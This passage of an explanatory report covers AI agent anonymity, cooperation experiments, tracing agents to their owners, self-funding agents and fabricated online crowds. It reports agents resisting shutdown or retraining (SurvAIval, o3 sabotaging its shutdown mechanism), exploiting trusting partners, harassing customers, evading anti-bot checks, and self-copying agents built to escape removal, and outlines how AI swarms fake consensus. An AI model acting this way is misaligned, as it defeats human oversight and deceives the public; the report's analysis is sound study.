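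Each infected player meets only one other player per round, so the number infected can at most double each round. Reaching a thousand players therefore takes at least 10 rounds, and reaching a million takes at least 20. As a rough calculation with the payoffs used above, suppose the cheat gets 5 per round until the contagion has spread, after k rounds, and 1 per round from then on. Cheating gains nothing over cooperating if d^k is at least 1/2, which requires a d of at least about 0.93 for a thousand players and 0.97 for a million.

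So the patience required rises slowly with population, which makes this counter-argument more serious than it may seem. Agents that deal with one another many times a minute might well be that patient. But *Group size and cooperation among strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016), summarising Kandori's result, notes that for any fixed level of patience, the threat becomes too remote once the population is large enough.

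Mistakes are a bigger difficulty, since a single accidental defection also starts the contagion. Ellison showed that players can recover if a shared random signal occasionally prompts them to cooperate again, and that this arrangement withstands a low rate of mistakes. How low the rate must be depends on the size of the population. If each player makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, a group of 12 will make one about every 83 rounds. A population of a million will make about a thousand every round, so a new contagion will start almost as soon as cooperation resumes.

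The arrangement also breaks down if some players defect no matter what. Wolitzky describes a result he proved with Takuo Sugaya about this case. Suppose each player has a 1% chance of being someone who always defects. A population of a million will contain about 10,000 of them, and nobody can tell whether the exact number is 10,000 or 10,001. A selfish player can therefore behave like one of them without noticeably changing how anyone else acts. Since defecting gives a higher payoff in every round, selfish players defect too, and the average payoff falls almost to what it would be if everyone defected. In a large enough population, this happens no matter how patient the players are or how small the fixed share of constant defectors is. Any large population of anonymous agents would probably contain some constant defectors, if only because people already use agents for fraud.

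Wolitzky and Sugaya found that cooperation collapses even if players know one another by name, when any given pair rarely meets. Each encounter tells a player what only one other player did, so the number of rounds needed to learn about everyone grows in proportion to the number of players. Any reward or punishment then comes too late to influence anyone's behaviour.

Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can gossip about everyone they know. News then spreads like a contagion, and the patience needed for cooperation grows only with the logarithm of the population. Kandori similarly concluded that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. Both remedies need lasting names, because a warning about a name is useless once its holder has dropped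 it.

Laboratory subjects do not cooperate easily with strangers. Duffy and Xie report that in an earlier experiment by Duffy and Ochs, a norm of cooperation emerged among players who kept the same partner but not among anonymous players who met in random pairs. Duffy and Xie's own experiment randomly matched 12 anonymous people in each round, either into pairs or into groups of six. Cooperation was significantly higher in the groups of six. That fits the theory, because a defector in a group of six provokes five other people at once, so the punishment arrives sooner. In a population of thousands, by contrast, most dealings would involve only a tiny fraction of the members.

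### Experiments with people

The clearest comparison of named and anonymous people comes from a video game called Clean Up. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 120 people, most in their early twenties, played in groups of five. Players earned money by collecting apples in an orchard. The apples grew more slowly as a nearby river filled with pollution. Any player could clean the river, but doing so meant leaving the apples to the others.

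Each group played 14 rounds of about two minutes. In the seven identifiable rounds, every player had a distinct colour and the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the seven anonymous rounds, the other players all looked alike and people could see only their own contribution. Half the groups played the anonymous rounds first.

Groups cleaned more and earned more when the players were identifiable. If identifiability had no effect, chance would produce F statistics as large as these (199.4 for cleaning and 89.4 for total earnings) less than once in 10,000 experiments, though an F statistic does not measure the size of a difference. Identifiable players were also better at taking turns at the river, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

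Players in the identifiable rounds could tell one another apart and could also see a running display of who was contributing. Neither condition matches an agent with a stable name but no visible record, so the experiment does not show how much a name alone would achieve.

Hughes and colleagues then had 120 software agents for each condition learn by trial and error, and found the same pattern. This is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds, because the researchers had built in a dislike of contributing less than the rest of the group and simulated anonymity by adding noise to the agents' information about one another's contributions. Most learning agents without such a motive do not cooperate in Clean Up at all. The simulation shows that concern for reputation could explain the human results, but an agent deployed to make money may have no such concern.

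### Experiments with AI agents

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight language models (7 to 12 billion parameters) that had no built-in motive of this kind, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

In one test, a model played a single round against a stranger. Half the time, the instructions said that future partners would see its choice on a public record, and half the time that the choice would be anonymous and unrecorded. The prospect of a record raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 3.9 points among ordinary models. When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the best possible reputation than against those with the next best. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models may exploit the most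 trustworthy partners when there are no consequences.

Another test placed agents in anonymised societies of five, where every pair played a match of ten rounds. Agents could see their current partner's earlier moves in the match, but they learned only how often agents had cooperated or defected overall in previous matches, without names. In some societies, two of the five were instructed to keep cooperating even when others defected. Their presence made the other reasoning agents more cooperative and the other ordinary agents less so. The test had no version with names, so the results show how agents behave under anonymity but not how much difference anonymity made.

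Jung and colleagues also found that reasoning models often worked out the best move for the current round and ignored the rest of the game. When the researchers added a sentence reminding a model that the best move now might not give the highest total, it cooperated more and for longer. An agent's patience, d in the recognition formula, may therefore depend partly on how its owner words the instructions.

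Larger models do not seem to be naturally more cooperative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four kinds of social dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. It then added various arrangements that make cooperation a rational choice. The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

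| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, who can see one's own past choices | 32% | Not calculated |
| New partners, who can also see past partners' choices | 23% | Not calculated |
| A mediator that can play on one's behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

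Reputation did much worse than repeated play, and the recognition formula cannot explain why. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is again one half. There was an 80% chance of another round after each one (d = 0.8), and partners could see an agent's last three rounds, so an agent that always defected could not hide it (q = 1). At these values, cooperating was the better policy if others would reward it.

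The models punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so agents had little to gain from a good reputation. Giving the models more information about their partners' past made matters slightly worse, perhaps because they handled long histories badly. Even a registry with perfect records of every agent could disappoint if the agents consulting it behaved like these models.

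Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation, and neither relies on anyone's past conduct. In the experiment, though, contract payments happened automatically. Outside a laboratory, someone has to be able to collect from the party that breaks the agreement, which requires identifying that party.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) got far better results from reputation. They gave 20 agents, all running on the small model GPT-4o mini, a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, and could gossip about the partner to others. It then decided whether to stay in contact. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and made investments that relied on a trustee to share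 the proceeds as promised. Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times and measured cooperation over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, agents with high scores formed dense clusters and cut off those that cheated. This may be why reputation worked much better there than in CoopEval, where players were paired at random and could punish a bad partner only by defecting. Some RepuNet agents also started with instructions to care about the group, which would have helped the clusters form.

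The agents without RepuNet still had memories and a network of contacts, but they had no way to evaluate one another. Comparing them with the agents that used RepuNet therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if the agents lost their names. RepuNet would probably fail in that case, because each assessment is a note about a particular agent.

Gossip added only a few percentage points in groups of 20, where agents often met the same partners again. Wolitzky's results suggest that it would matter much more in a large population, where most encounters are with strangers. However, gossip may not deter cheating well, because deterrence depends on warnings and about 90% of the gossip was positive. Most models in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues were also reluctant to report a cheat.

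### From small groups to swarms

The largest group in any of these experiments had 20 members. Going from 20 agents to 20,000 would not necessarily make cooperation harder in every respect. Agents can interact very quickly, which raises d because the next round comes sooner. They can also easily share information about thousands of other agents, which is the kind of gossip that large populations need. If their names were stable, large numbers of agents might sustain cooperation better than equally large numbers of people. But faster interaction does not raise q, and with the payoffs used here, raising d does not help when partners recognise fewer than half of past defectors.

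None of the experiments with AI agents let a participant abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one, so Friedman and Resnick's central prediction remains untested for AI. We do not know whether language models would abandon their names when doing so benefited them, or whether they would distrust newcomers. CoopEval's results suggest they might not distrust newcomers, since its models treated partners with no history better than partners that had just cooperated. An agent that cheated and kept changing its name could have exploited this indefinitely.

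The experiments also gave every agent its own score. In a swarm with one owner, all the agents' gains go to the same place, and losing one name matters little to an owner who has hundreds. Such a swarm can sacrifice members in a way that no player in these games could. Its agents may cooperate easily among themselves, because agents that share a goal, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, do not need reputations to keep them from cheating one another. People and agents outside the swarm still need names and records to work together, and they do not know how many of the strangers they meet belong to it.

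## How an action loses its link to a responsible party

Names and records help only if they lead to someone who can be penalized. For an agent that runs on a vendor's model, an investigator has to connect five things: the action, the agent that took it, the session in which the model chose it, the vendor account behind the session, and the principal who controls the account. A session is a continuous series of requests to a model, such as those an agent makes while working on one task.

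Chocron and colleagues give the example of a price-monitoring agent whose faulty settings cause it to overwhelm another company's server with requests. Suppose the server belongs to an online shop. The agent's owner means no harm and may not know anything is wrong, so the shop only needs to find the owner and ask them to fix it. Finding the owner requires establishing four links, each of which can fail.

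### Recognising the agent

An online shop's logs show the network address behind each request and a user-agent string, a short text that names the visitor's software. Anyone can make their software send a false string, so the shop can rely on it only if the AI agent's developer publishes both the string and the network addresses the agent uses. The shop can then check whether a request with that string came from one of those addresses.

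Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents in their index had published strings and addresses that a website could check in this way. Six of the 30 imitate human traffic, and the shop would probably mistake them for customers. ChatGPT Agent's signed requests are the hardest to fake, but a website can trace them only to OpenAI.

People who deal with agents directly often get no better information. The index lists 21 agents with no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI, and only three that support watermarks in the media they generate. Platforms that let businesses build agents generally leave it to each business to tell its customers that they are dealing with AI. These figures cover only what developers had made public by the end of 2025, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents.

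Some developers present imitating humans as a feature. Browser Use markets its agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, so it need not obey robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors should avoid on a website. The argument has some merit, since people don't announce that they are shopping for someone else. But an agent can check prices fast enough to overwhelm a shop's server, which a human assistant could not do.

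### The attribution gap

Even if the shop works out that a single agent is sending the requests, it still does not know which vendor runs the agent's model. If it guesses correctly, it can only describe web traffic to the vendor, whose logs contain the model's inputs and outputs. The owner's software turns the model's replies into web requests and may shorten or rewrite pages before the model reads them, so the vendor would have little to search for among the many sessions active at the time.

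The vendor knows the account but does not see the flood of traffic at the shop, so it has no reason to investigate. Neither the shop nor the vendor can connect the act to the account on its own, a problem Chocron and colleagues call the attribution gap. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in this position in July 2026, and learned whose agents were responsible only when their separate investigations connected.

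A watermark in the model's text would not identify the customer running the agent, because a vendor's customers all share the same models and a watermark can show at best which model wrote a message. Chocron and colleagues instead propose planting distinctive content for the agent to read and asking vendors to search their logs for it.

### What speed and volume add

Chocron and colleagues do not consider agents inherently more anonymous than humans, because agents use the same networks, email services and phone systems and leave many of the same traces. A person who flooded the shop with an ordinary script would also be hard to find. But agents can cause many more incidents, including ones that nobody intended.

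A single task can start several agents and sessions, each of which may need its own trace. Chocron and colleagues compare this to the reporting of software flaws. Reports to the main public catalogue rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST added details to nearly 42,000 of them, 45% more than in any earlier year. Its backlog still grew, and it had to start choosing which flaws to handle first. Tracing an agent may be harder to speed up, because it requires several organisations to share records, often under a court order.

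Delay can also destroy evidence. Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors keep their logs for a limited time. If a vendor deleted its logs after 30 days and investigators needed 60 to get a court order, the logs would already be gone.

Existing records also tend to be designed as if a person were behind each action. Participants at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) warned of a "traceability crisis" as agents pass work across tools and organisations. For example, if an agent uses an employee's login, the log may list the employee as the person who acted.

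An owner who intended no harm may not be looking for a problem. Chocron and colleagues describe an agent whose owner tells it to reduce customer cancellations. The agent finds that messages that make customers feel guilty work well, and it gradually starts harassing them. The customers notice, but the owner may see only that cancellations are falling. Many owners would probably stop such an agent if they knew, so better attribution could prevent a lot of harm without any penalty.

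### From the account to the principal

A vendor that finds the right account may still not know who is responsible. HubSpot's agents, for instance, run on OpenAI models that HubSpot selects automatically, so OpenAI's customer is presumably HubSpot. An investigator would have to ask HubSpot which business set up the agent. Each further intermediary adds another request for records, perhaps in another country.

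Payments for the account may also fail to show who made them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that some services accept cryptocurrency as payment for language model use. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls its funds, and nobody has to verify that person's identity. If the service did not check identities either, an investigator could end up tracing the account to a wallet but not to a person.

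### Models on private hardware

When an agent's owner runs its model on a machine they control, no vendor has logs, because the requests never pass through a vendor's servers. The owner controls the only record of the model's inputs and replies, and can delete it. Chocron and colleagues therefore exclude such agents from their tracing method. Investigators can still follow the agent's email accounts, payments and network traffic, as they would with a human suspect. If the owner rents the machine, the hosting company may know the customer's name, even if it has no record of what the model wrote.

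Chocron and colleagues think their method would cover most of the agents that matter, because the strongest models are available only through vendors and even criminals want them. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government bodies. But such cases probably make attackers seem more reliant on vendors than they are. Anthropic could disclose the spying campaign because it could see what its customers were doing. If a group had run a model on its own hardware, there would have been no vendor to report it. Spam and simple fraud also don't require the best models.

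Attackers can also use other people's machines. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a malicious agent looked for exposed language models to hijack as part of a scheme to mine cryptocurrency. An investigator who traced the agent to the machine running its model could find another victim instead of the attacker.

### How many actors are there?

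So far, the investigator has known which agent to trace. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a case in which even that is unclear. In 2030, your Claude app offers to speed up your home internet. You tap "Yes", and Claude starts 17 copies of itself. Some measure the network's speed, while others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents examines your router and the networks nearby, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them all. After 20 minutes, Alexa reports that it can improve the connection by 60% and offers to show you the details, which you decline.

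Three months later, two FBI agents come to your door. Your home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, which may be a serious crime. One or more AIs found networks with weak security and logged in with default passwords.

Claude finds that the Qwen agents consulted MeshBoost, a network-mapping service that uses AI. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it. The Qwen agents shut down months ago. MeshBoost says its AIs only pass on information from users, and the other AIs insist that they followed your instructions.

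Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors are in the story. The answer depends on what counts as one actor, and each way of counting creates a different problem for anyone trying to impose a penalty.

| What counts as one actor | Number in the story | Problem with penalising on this basis |
|---|---|---|
| A product or service | Five: Claude, GPT-7, Qwen, Alexa and MeshBoost | A penalty for "Claude" would affect copies all over the world that had no part in this |
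| A running copy | At least 18 copies of Claude, plus an unknown number of others | The Qwen copies no longer exist, and nobody can find build 3847.20b |
| A group of AIs with the same goal | Perhaps one, if they all wanted a faster connection; more if MeshBoost's AIs had other aims | Nobody can observe the goals directly |
| A human or company behind the AIs | At least two: you and MeshBoost's operator | You approved a faster connection, not a break-in |

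Counting by underlying model would give yet another answer, because Alexa already runs partly on a version of Claude.

### Thin identity finds the human

Thin identity answers only the last of these questions, by linking each action to a human principal. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. In one version of their story, thin identity would be enough. One person tricks a copy of GPT-7 into building a network of hijacked home routers. GPT-7 starts 15 Qwen agents to help, and they lead an innocent Claude into a trap. The investigators need to find that person, and it does not matter whether the 15 Qwen agents count as one actor or 15.

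In another version, nobody meant any harm. One of MeshBoost's AIs may have wrongly told the others that the networks were open to the public, or one of the Claude copies may have assumed it. A court cannot decide whether a human was careless until it knows which AI made the mistake and who was responsible for that AI. Arbel and colleagues add that everyone who makes or uses agents has some reason to want them to be hard to trace, since any agent might cause an expensive accident. Owners who have done nothing wrong may therefore be slow to adopt better identification voluntarily.

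Even a perfect system of thin identity would leave some harm undeterred. The owner may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. More fundamentally, the owner may have taken every reasonable precaution. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree, and a legal system that can punish only Walmart. The company may have had no way to foresee the attack, but the employee could have prevented it by not carrying it out. Agents also make many decisions that their owners do not foresee, and an owner who checked each one would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

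This is a good argument that penalties for owners have limits. It doesn't follow that penalties for agents would work, because that depends on whether an agent has anything to lose.

### Whether a penalty would matter to an agent

Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty can influence an agent whether or not it is conscious. An agent that pursues a goal already changes its plans when one route becomes slow or expensive, so it should also change them when breaking the law would hinder that goal.

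The evidence is mixed on whether shutdown would serve as such a penalty. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated user gave them a decision about themselves, such as whether to report their own errors or hand over to a replacement. In 26.4% of runs, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents that resist shutdown would not necessarily obey the law to avoid it.

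The results suggest that the threat of shutdown would influence some models much more than others. They also suggest a trade-off, because an agent that doesn't mind being turned off is safer for its user but harder to deter with that threat.

### Why sanctioning one copy may deter nothing

A penalty can deter an agent only if it affects whatever has the goal the agent is pursuing. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to stop. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own property before a court can take it. The law has to treat the twins as two actors and punish Betty in the first case, but treat them as one actor and punish both in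 the second.

Suppose that 100 copies of an AI share a goal, and each has $500 in its own account. One copy makes $10,000 from fraud and immediately spends it on the goal. If a court seizes that copy's account and deletes the copy, the group loses $500 and one easily replaced member, but is still $9,500 ahead. Seizing all 100 accounts would cost the group $50,000, which is more than it gained from the fraud.

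But if each copy cares only about its own task, seizing all the accounts punishes 99 copies that did nothing wrong. It also weakens their reason to behave well, since they can lose their money however they act. The court would have to know which kind of group it was dealing with, but the two kinds might look the same from outside.

Arbel and colleagues cite a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because the wording may just have made shutdown sound more serious, and small changes in instructions often alter what models do.

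Even if investigators could read an agent's goals, they would still have to decide where the agent begins and ends. An agent may start on one model and later receive a new model, new instructions and new memories, until nothing of the original remains. Someone may copy the model but not its memories, or copy both and give each copy a different task. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether two copies are the same agent, because they can act alike for different reasons.

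The choice of boundary already has practical consequences. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the learned parameters) of its models, partly to reduce the risk that they will resist shutdown. As Arbel and colleagues point out, this can reassure an AI only if the goal belongs to the model itself, rather than to each conversation separately.

The law can sometimes avoid this problem, as it does with companies. A company's staff and owners change constantly, but a court can fine the company without deciding which of them was at fault. Arbel and colleagues build on this by proposing "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AIs would run. Without such a structure, thick identity depends on AIs having stable goals and clear boundaries, and many of today's agents may have neither.

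### Agents that pay their own way

Thin identity can fail for another reason: there may no longer be a principal. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources it needs to keep running and acts without continuing human involvement. It has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it works without real-time human supervision.
- **Resource autonomy:** it earns and spends enough to keep itself running without a human sponsor.
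- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its methods or tools when conditions change.

Resource autonomy has a simple test. Over a given period, the agent's expected revenue has to at least cover its costs:

expected revenue ≥ model use + other tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

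An agent that passes this test still depends on its hosting company, which can turn the agent off no matter how much money the agent has. Qu and colleagues therefore add a persistence test, which requires the agent to start new copies faster than others can remove them. If hosts remove two copies a day and the agent starts three, it will survive and spread.

### What people have observed by late 2026

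iLands, a platform where people create agents meant to support themselves financially, is the clearest large-scale experiment. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes how its agents sent unsolicited emails to journalists, lawyers and academics in September 2026. One offered to fact-check an article for $20. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. The founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. If so, the agents had considerable operational independence. By October 23, iLands counted 77,508 active agents, of which 5,210 had acted at least once through an outside social media account.

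The evidence that the agents can support themselves is much weaker. Tang, the founder, wrote in a post shared by the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) that the average agent spent about 230 of the platform's tokens a day, or about 23 cents. Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents had run out of tokens and become inactive. But new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, which would last 13 to 43 days at the average rate, so many may not have needed to earn anything yet. Tang also said the company was covering much of the real cost.

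At these prices, an agent needs very little income. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying an article from an iLands agent called Sarah Kelly. If the platform took no cut, that $8 would cover an average agent's costs for about 35 days. But few agents seem to find such customers. Koebler quotes an email from one agent with the subject line "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying".

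Simulations suggest that AI models vary widely in their ability to run a business. In *CEO Arena* (2026), language models and a simple set of fixed rules ran 216 companies in competitive markets. Companies run by GPT-6 Astra scored about $117,000 on average, but 145 of the 216 companies ended with a negative score, and five of the eight language models did worse on average than the fixed rules. If real markets work similarly, a few of the strongest models might be able to fund themselves long before most agents can.

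Agents also have to avoid losing what they earn. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases when a seller asked for a second payment for data they had already bought. An agent that can be cheated this easily would struggle to survive on its own income.

Earlier experiments came closer in some respects. According to Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* (2026), Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey, obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters launched a cryptocurrency that briefly reached a value of $1 billion. But Truth Terminal's creator is publicly known. On Spore.fun, which began in 2024, agents have their own wallets, issue cryptocurrencies to pay their costs and create successor agents. Hu and Rong write that even the people who launch these agents cannot shut them down unilaterally. Some of the agents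 have died out. Qu and colleagues describe both projects as limited because most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies.

The agents on Spore.fun are hard to control because they run in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer's processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains that an agent can create its secret keys inside one, so the person who launched it cannot take its money or sign in its place. Networks of volunteers can supply the computers, and if one computer goes offline, the agent may be able to continue on another. Hu and Rong treat this independence as a matter of degree because it depends on how well the underlying network resists interference.

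None of these systems has clearly shown all four properties at once. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote in October that AIs had already broken into other systems and broken out of their own restrictions, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents soon, because wallets, automated hosting and agents that can earn money already exist separately. That is plausible, but combining them is difficult because websites block automated accounts, and a method that makes money one month may fail the next.

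### Why there may be no principal to trace

Somebody has to launch a self-sovereign agent, so investigators might still be able to find its creator. Whether the creator is also its principal depends partly on where the money goes. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements, two of which pay the creator. In one, the creator and all the copies share a wallet. In the other, each copy keeps its own wallet and passes some of its profits to the creator. Both leave a payment trail to the creator, and a shared wallet also lets the creator cut off the agent's funds. Qu and colleagues expect these two arrangements to come first because they reward the creator.

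In the third arrangement, each copy keeps everything it earns. The creator receives nothing, gives no instructions and may be unable to stop the copies. The creator might have released the agent anonymously as an experiment, or might have died. Once several generations of copies have changed their own methods, it may also be hard to show that a harmful act resulted from anything the creator did. Hu and Rong argue that responsibility then spreads among the designers, the people who supply the computers, those who run the underlying network and those who trade with the agent. Each contributed something, but it is possible that none chose the act or could have prevented it.

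A court could instead try to penalise the agent itself. A fine is a greater threat to an agent that needs money to keep running than to one whose owner pays the bills. But nobody can disable the agent's wallet without the key, and a copy that expects a fine can send its money to another copy first.

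## Fabricated crowds: one actor posing as many

An owner can also use copies of an agent to look like a crowd. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many independent ones. The victims may see every account involved without knowing that they all have the same owner. This matters wherever people treat numbers as evidence, such as in votes, product ratings or arguments where one side seems to have more support.

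### Why a system cannot simply count its members

*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur, set out the problem for peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central operator. Such a system might store a file on five computers so that it survives if four fail. If the five are actually one computer using five names, a single failure destroys the file.

If no trusted authority can say which names belong to whom, a member of the system can test newcomers itself or rely on other members to vouch for them. Douceur proved that both methods have serious limits.

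A test has to use up an ordinary computer's resources, as a hard puzzle with a short time limit would. One ordinary computer cannot solve two such puzzles in time, so two solutions suggest two computers. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 1,000 puzzles and pass as 1,000 members. The tests also have to be simultaneous. Otherwise the attacker can use one machine to solve any number of puzzles in turn, each under a different name.

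Vouching can make things worse. Suppose the system accepts any newcomer that three members vouch for. An attacker who gets three names accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one ordinary computer can get many names accepted. It can divide 300 honest members into 100 groups of three and show each group a different name. The system then accepts all 100 names, because three honest members vouch for each.

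Without an authority, counting is reliable only if all members have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all the names at the same time, and more members must vouch for a newcomer than there are faulty members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system. He also noted that some systems rely on an authority implicitly, for example when they identify computers by network addresses that a central body allocates.

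A fee for each name can still limit the attack if the fee exceeds what an attacker earns from each false name. Other researchers often reached the same conclusion as Douceur. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification by an authority or described the problem without solving it.

### What AI adds to a false identity

In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) found that a fake account cost about one euro cent on Instagram or X and about 72 cents on the Russian network VKontakte. At the X price of 1.3 cents, 10,000 accounts would cost €130. But making them behave like 10,000 different people used to take a lot of labour, so attackers often had them repeat the same text or just press "like".

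An AI agent can write separately for each account and give each one its own memory, style and history. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, and another file helps the agent keep continuity between sessions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to a "programmable persona". An owner could invent a nurse and a retired welder and have them chat about gardening for a year before either mentions an election.

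Friedman and Resnick found that making newcomers earn trust could deter people from abandoning a name with a bad reputation. AI agents weaken this deterrent because they could earn trust for thousands of names at once, which would take a person much more time and effort.

### What goes wrong when people count heads

Reputation systems are an easy target. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that holds four identities, A, B, C and D, and uses the first three to report good dealings with D. Suppose D has had five real customers and cheated two of them, so 60% of its reviews are good. Reviews from A, B and C raise that to 75%. With 35 false reviewers instead of three, it would be 95%. The false reviewers can also praise one another to look established.

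The system could discard these reviews if it could trace them all to D's owner. Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no deployed reputation system met the requirements they set for agents, which included resistance to Sybil attacks.

A small number of false identities can change the result of a close vote. If 1,000 people split 520 to 480, adding 41 false votes to the losing side reverses the result. Public elections have some protection because an electoral roll, kept by a trusted authority, ties each vote to a person. Online polls often have nothing similar. Some computer networks also make decisions by vote, and are designed to work as long as fewer than a third of the voters are hostile. If each hostile member can pose as ten, 48 hostile members out of 1,000 can exceed that limit.

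Public comment on proposed laws and rules should be less vulnerable to fabricated crowds, because officials are supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count them. But comments also supply facts, and agents can write five hundred different invented accounts of how a rule would ruin a family business. Those accounts could mislead even an official who doesn't count comments.

In a large market, a trader usually gains little by misreporting what it wants, because it is too small to move prices. In *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, Nag (2025) found that, in one design for trading indivisible goods, this holds only if every principal's share of the identities shrinks toward zero as the market grows. A principal that keeps 10% of the identities can still profit from coordinated false reports, even though each identity looks too small to matter. Nag also calculated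 how much identities would have to cost to remove the profit. The exact results apply only to this design, but any regulator that judges competition by counting traders could mistake one principal's identities for separate competitors.

### How a swarm could fabricate a consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, examines how this problem affects public opinion. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied wording, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

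The operator of such a swarm might first map online communities and what they care about. The agents then join several communities that have little contact with one another and introduce the same idea in each, worded to suit that community. They like one another's posts to make the idea look popular. Because its supporters seem to have nothing else in common, readers may believe that many kinds of people agree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people change their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Some readers therefore adopt the idea and share it, adding real supporters to the fake ones. The agents can also test many versions of the message and keep those that get the best response.

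A fabricated crowd also damages a group's ability to judge well, which depends on its members judging independently. Suppose 100 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If 20 coordinated agents join and all give the wrong answer, the chance of a correct majority falls to about 46%. With 30 such agents, it falls to about 13%.

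Checking individual claims does little to stop one actor from posing as many. The deception is the impression that many separate people hold a view, which no single post has to assert. A post may be true, or it may contain only an opinion, such as a loss of confidence in the electoral commission. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want defenders to look at where posts come from and whether accounts are coordinating. Platforms would then also not have to judge what is true, although the article notes that professional fact-checkers have proved remarkably accurate.

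The article describes further harms. Swarms could harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, or fill the web with text that later AI models learn from. They could spread doubts about courts and election officials until people accept "emergency" measures such as postponing a vote. Even an exposed swarm could help its operator, because people would start to suspect that genuine opponents were bots.

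### What people have documented

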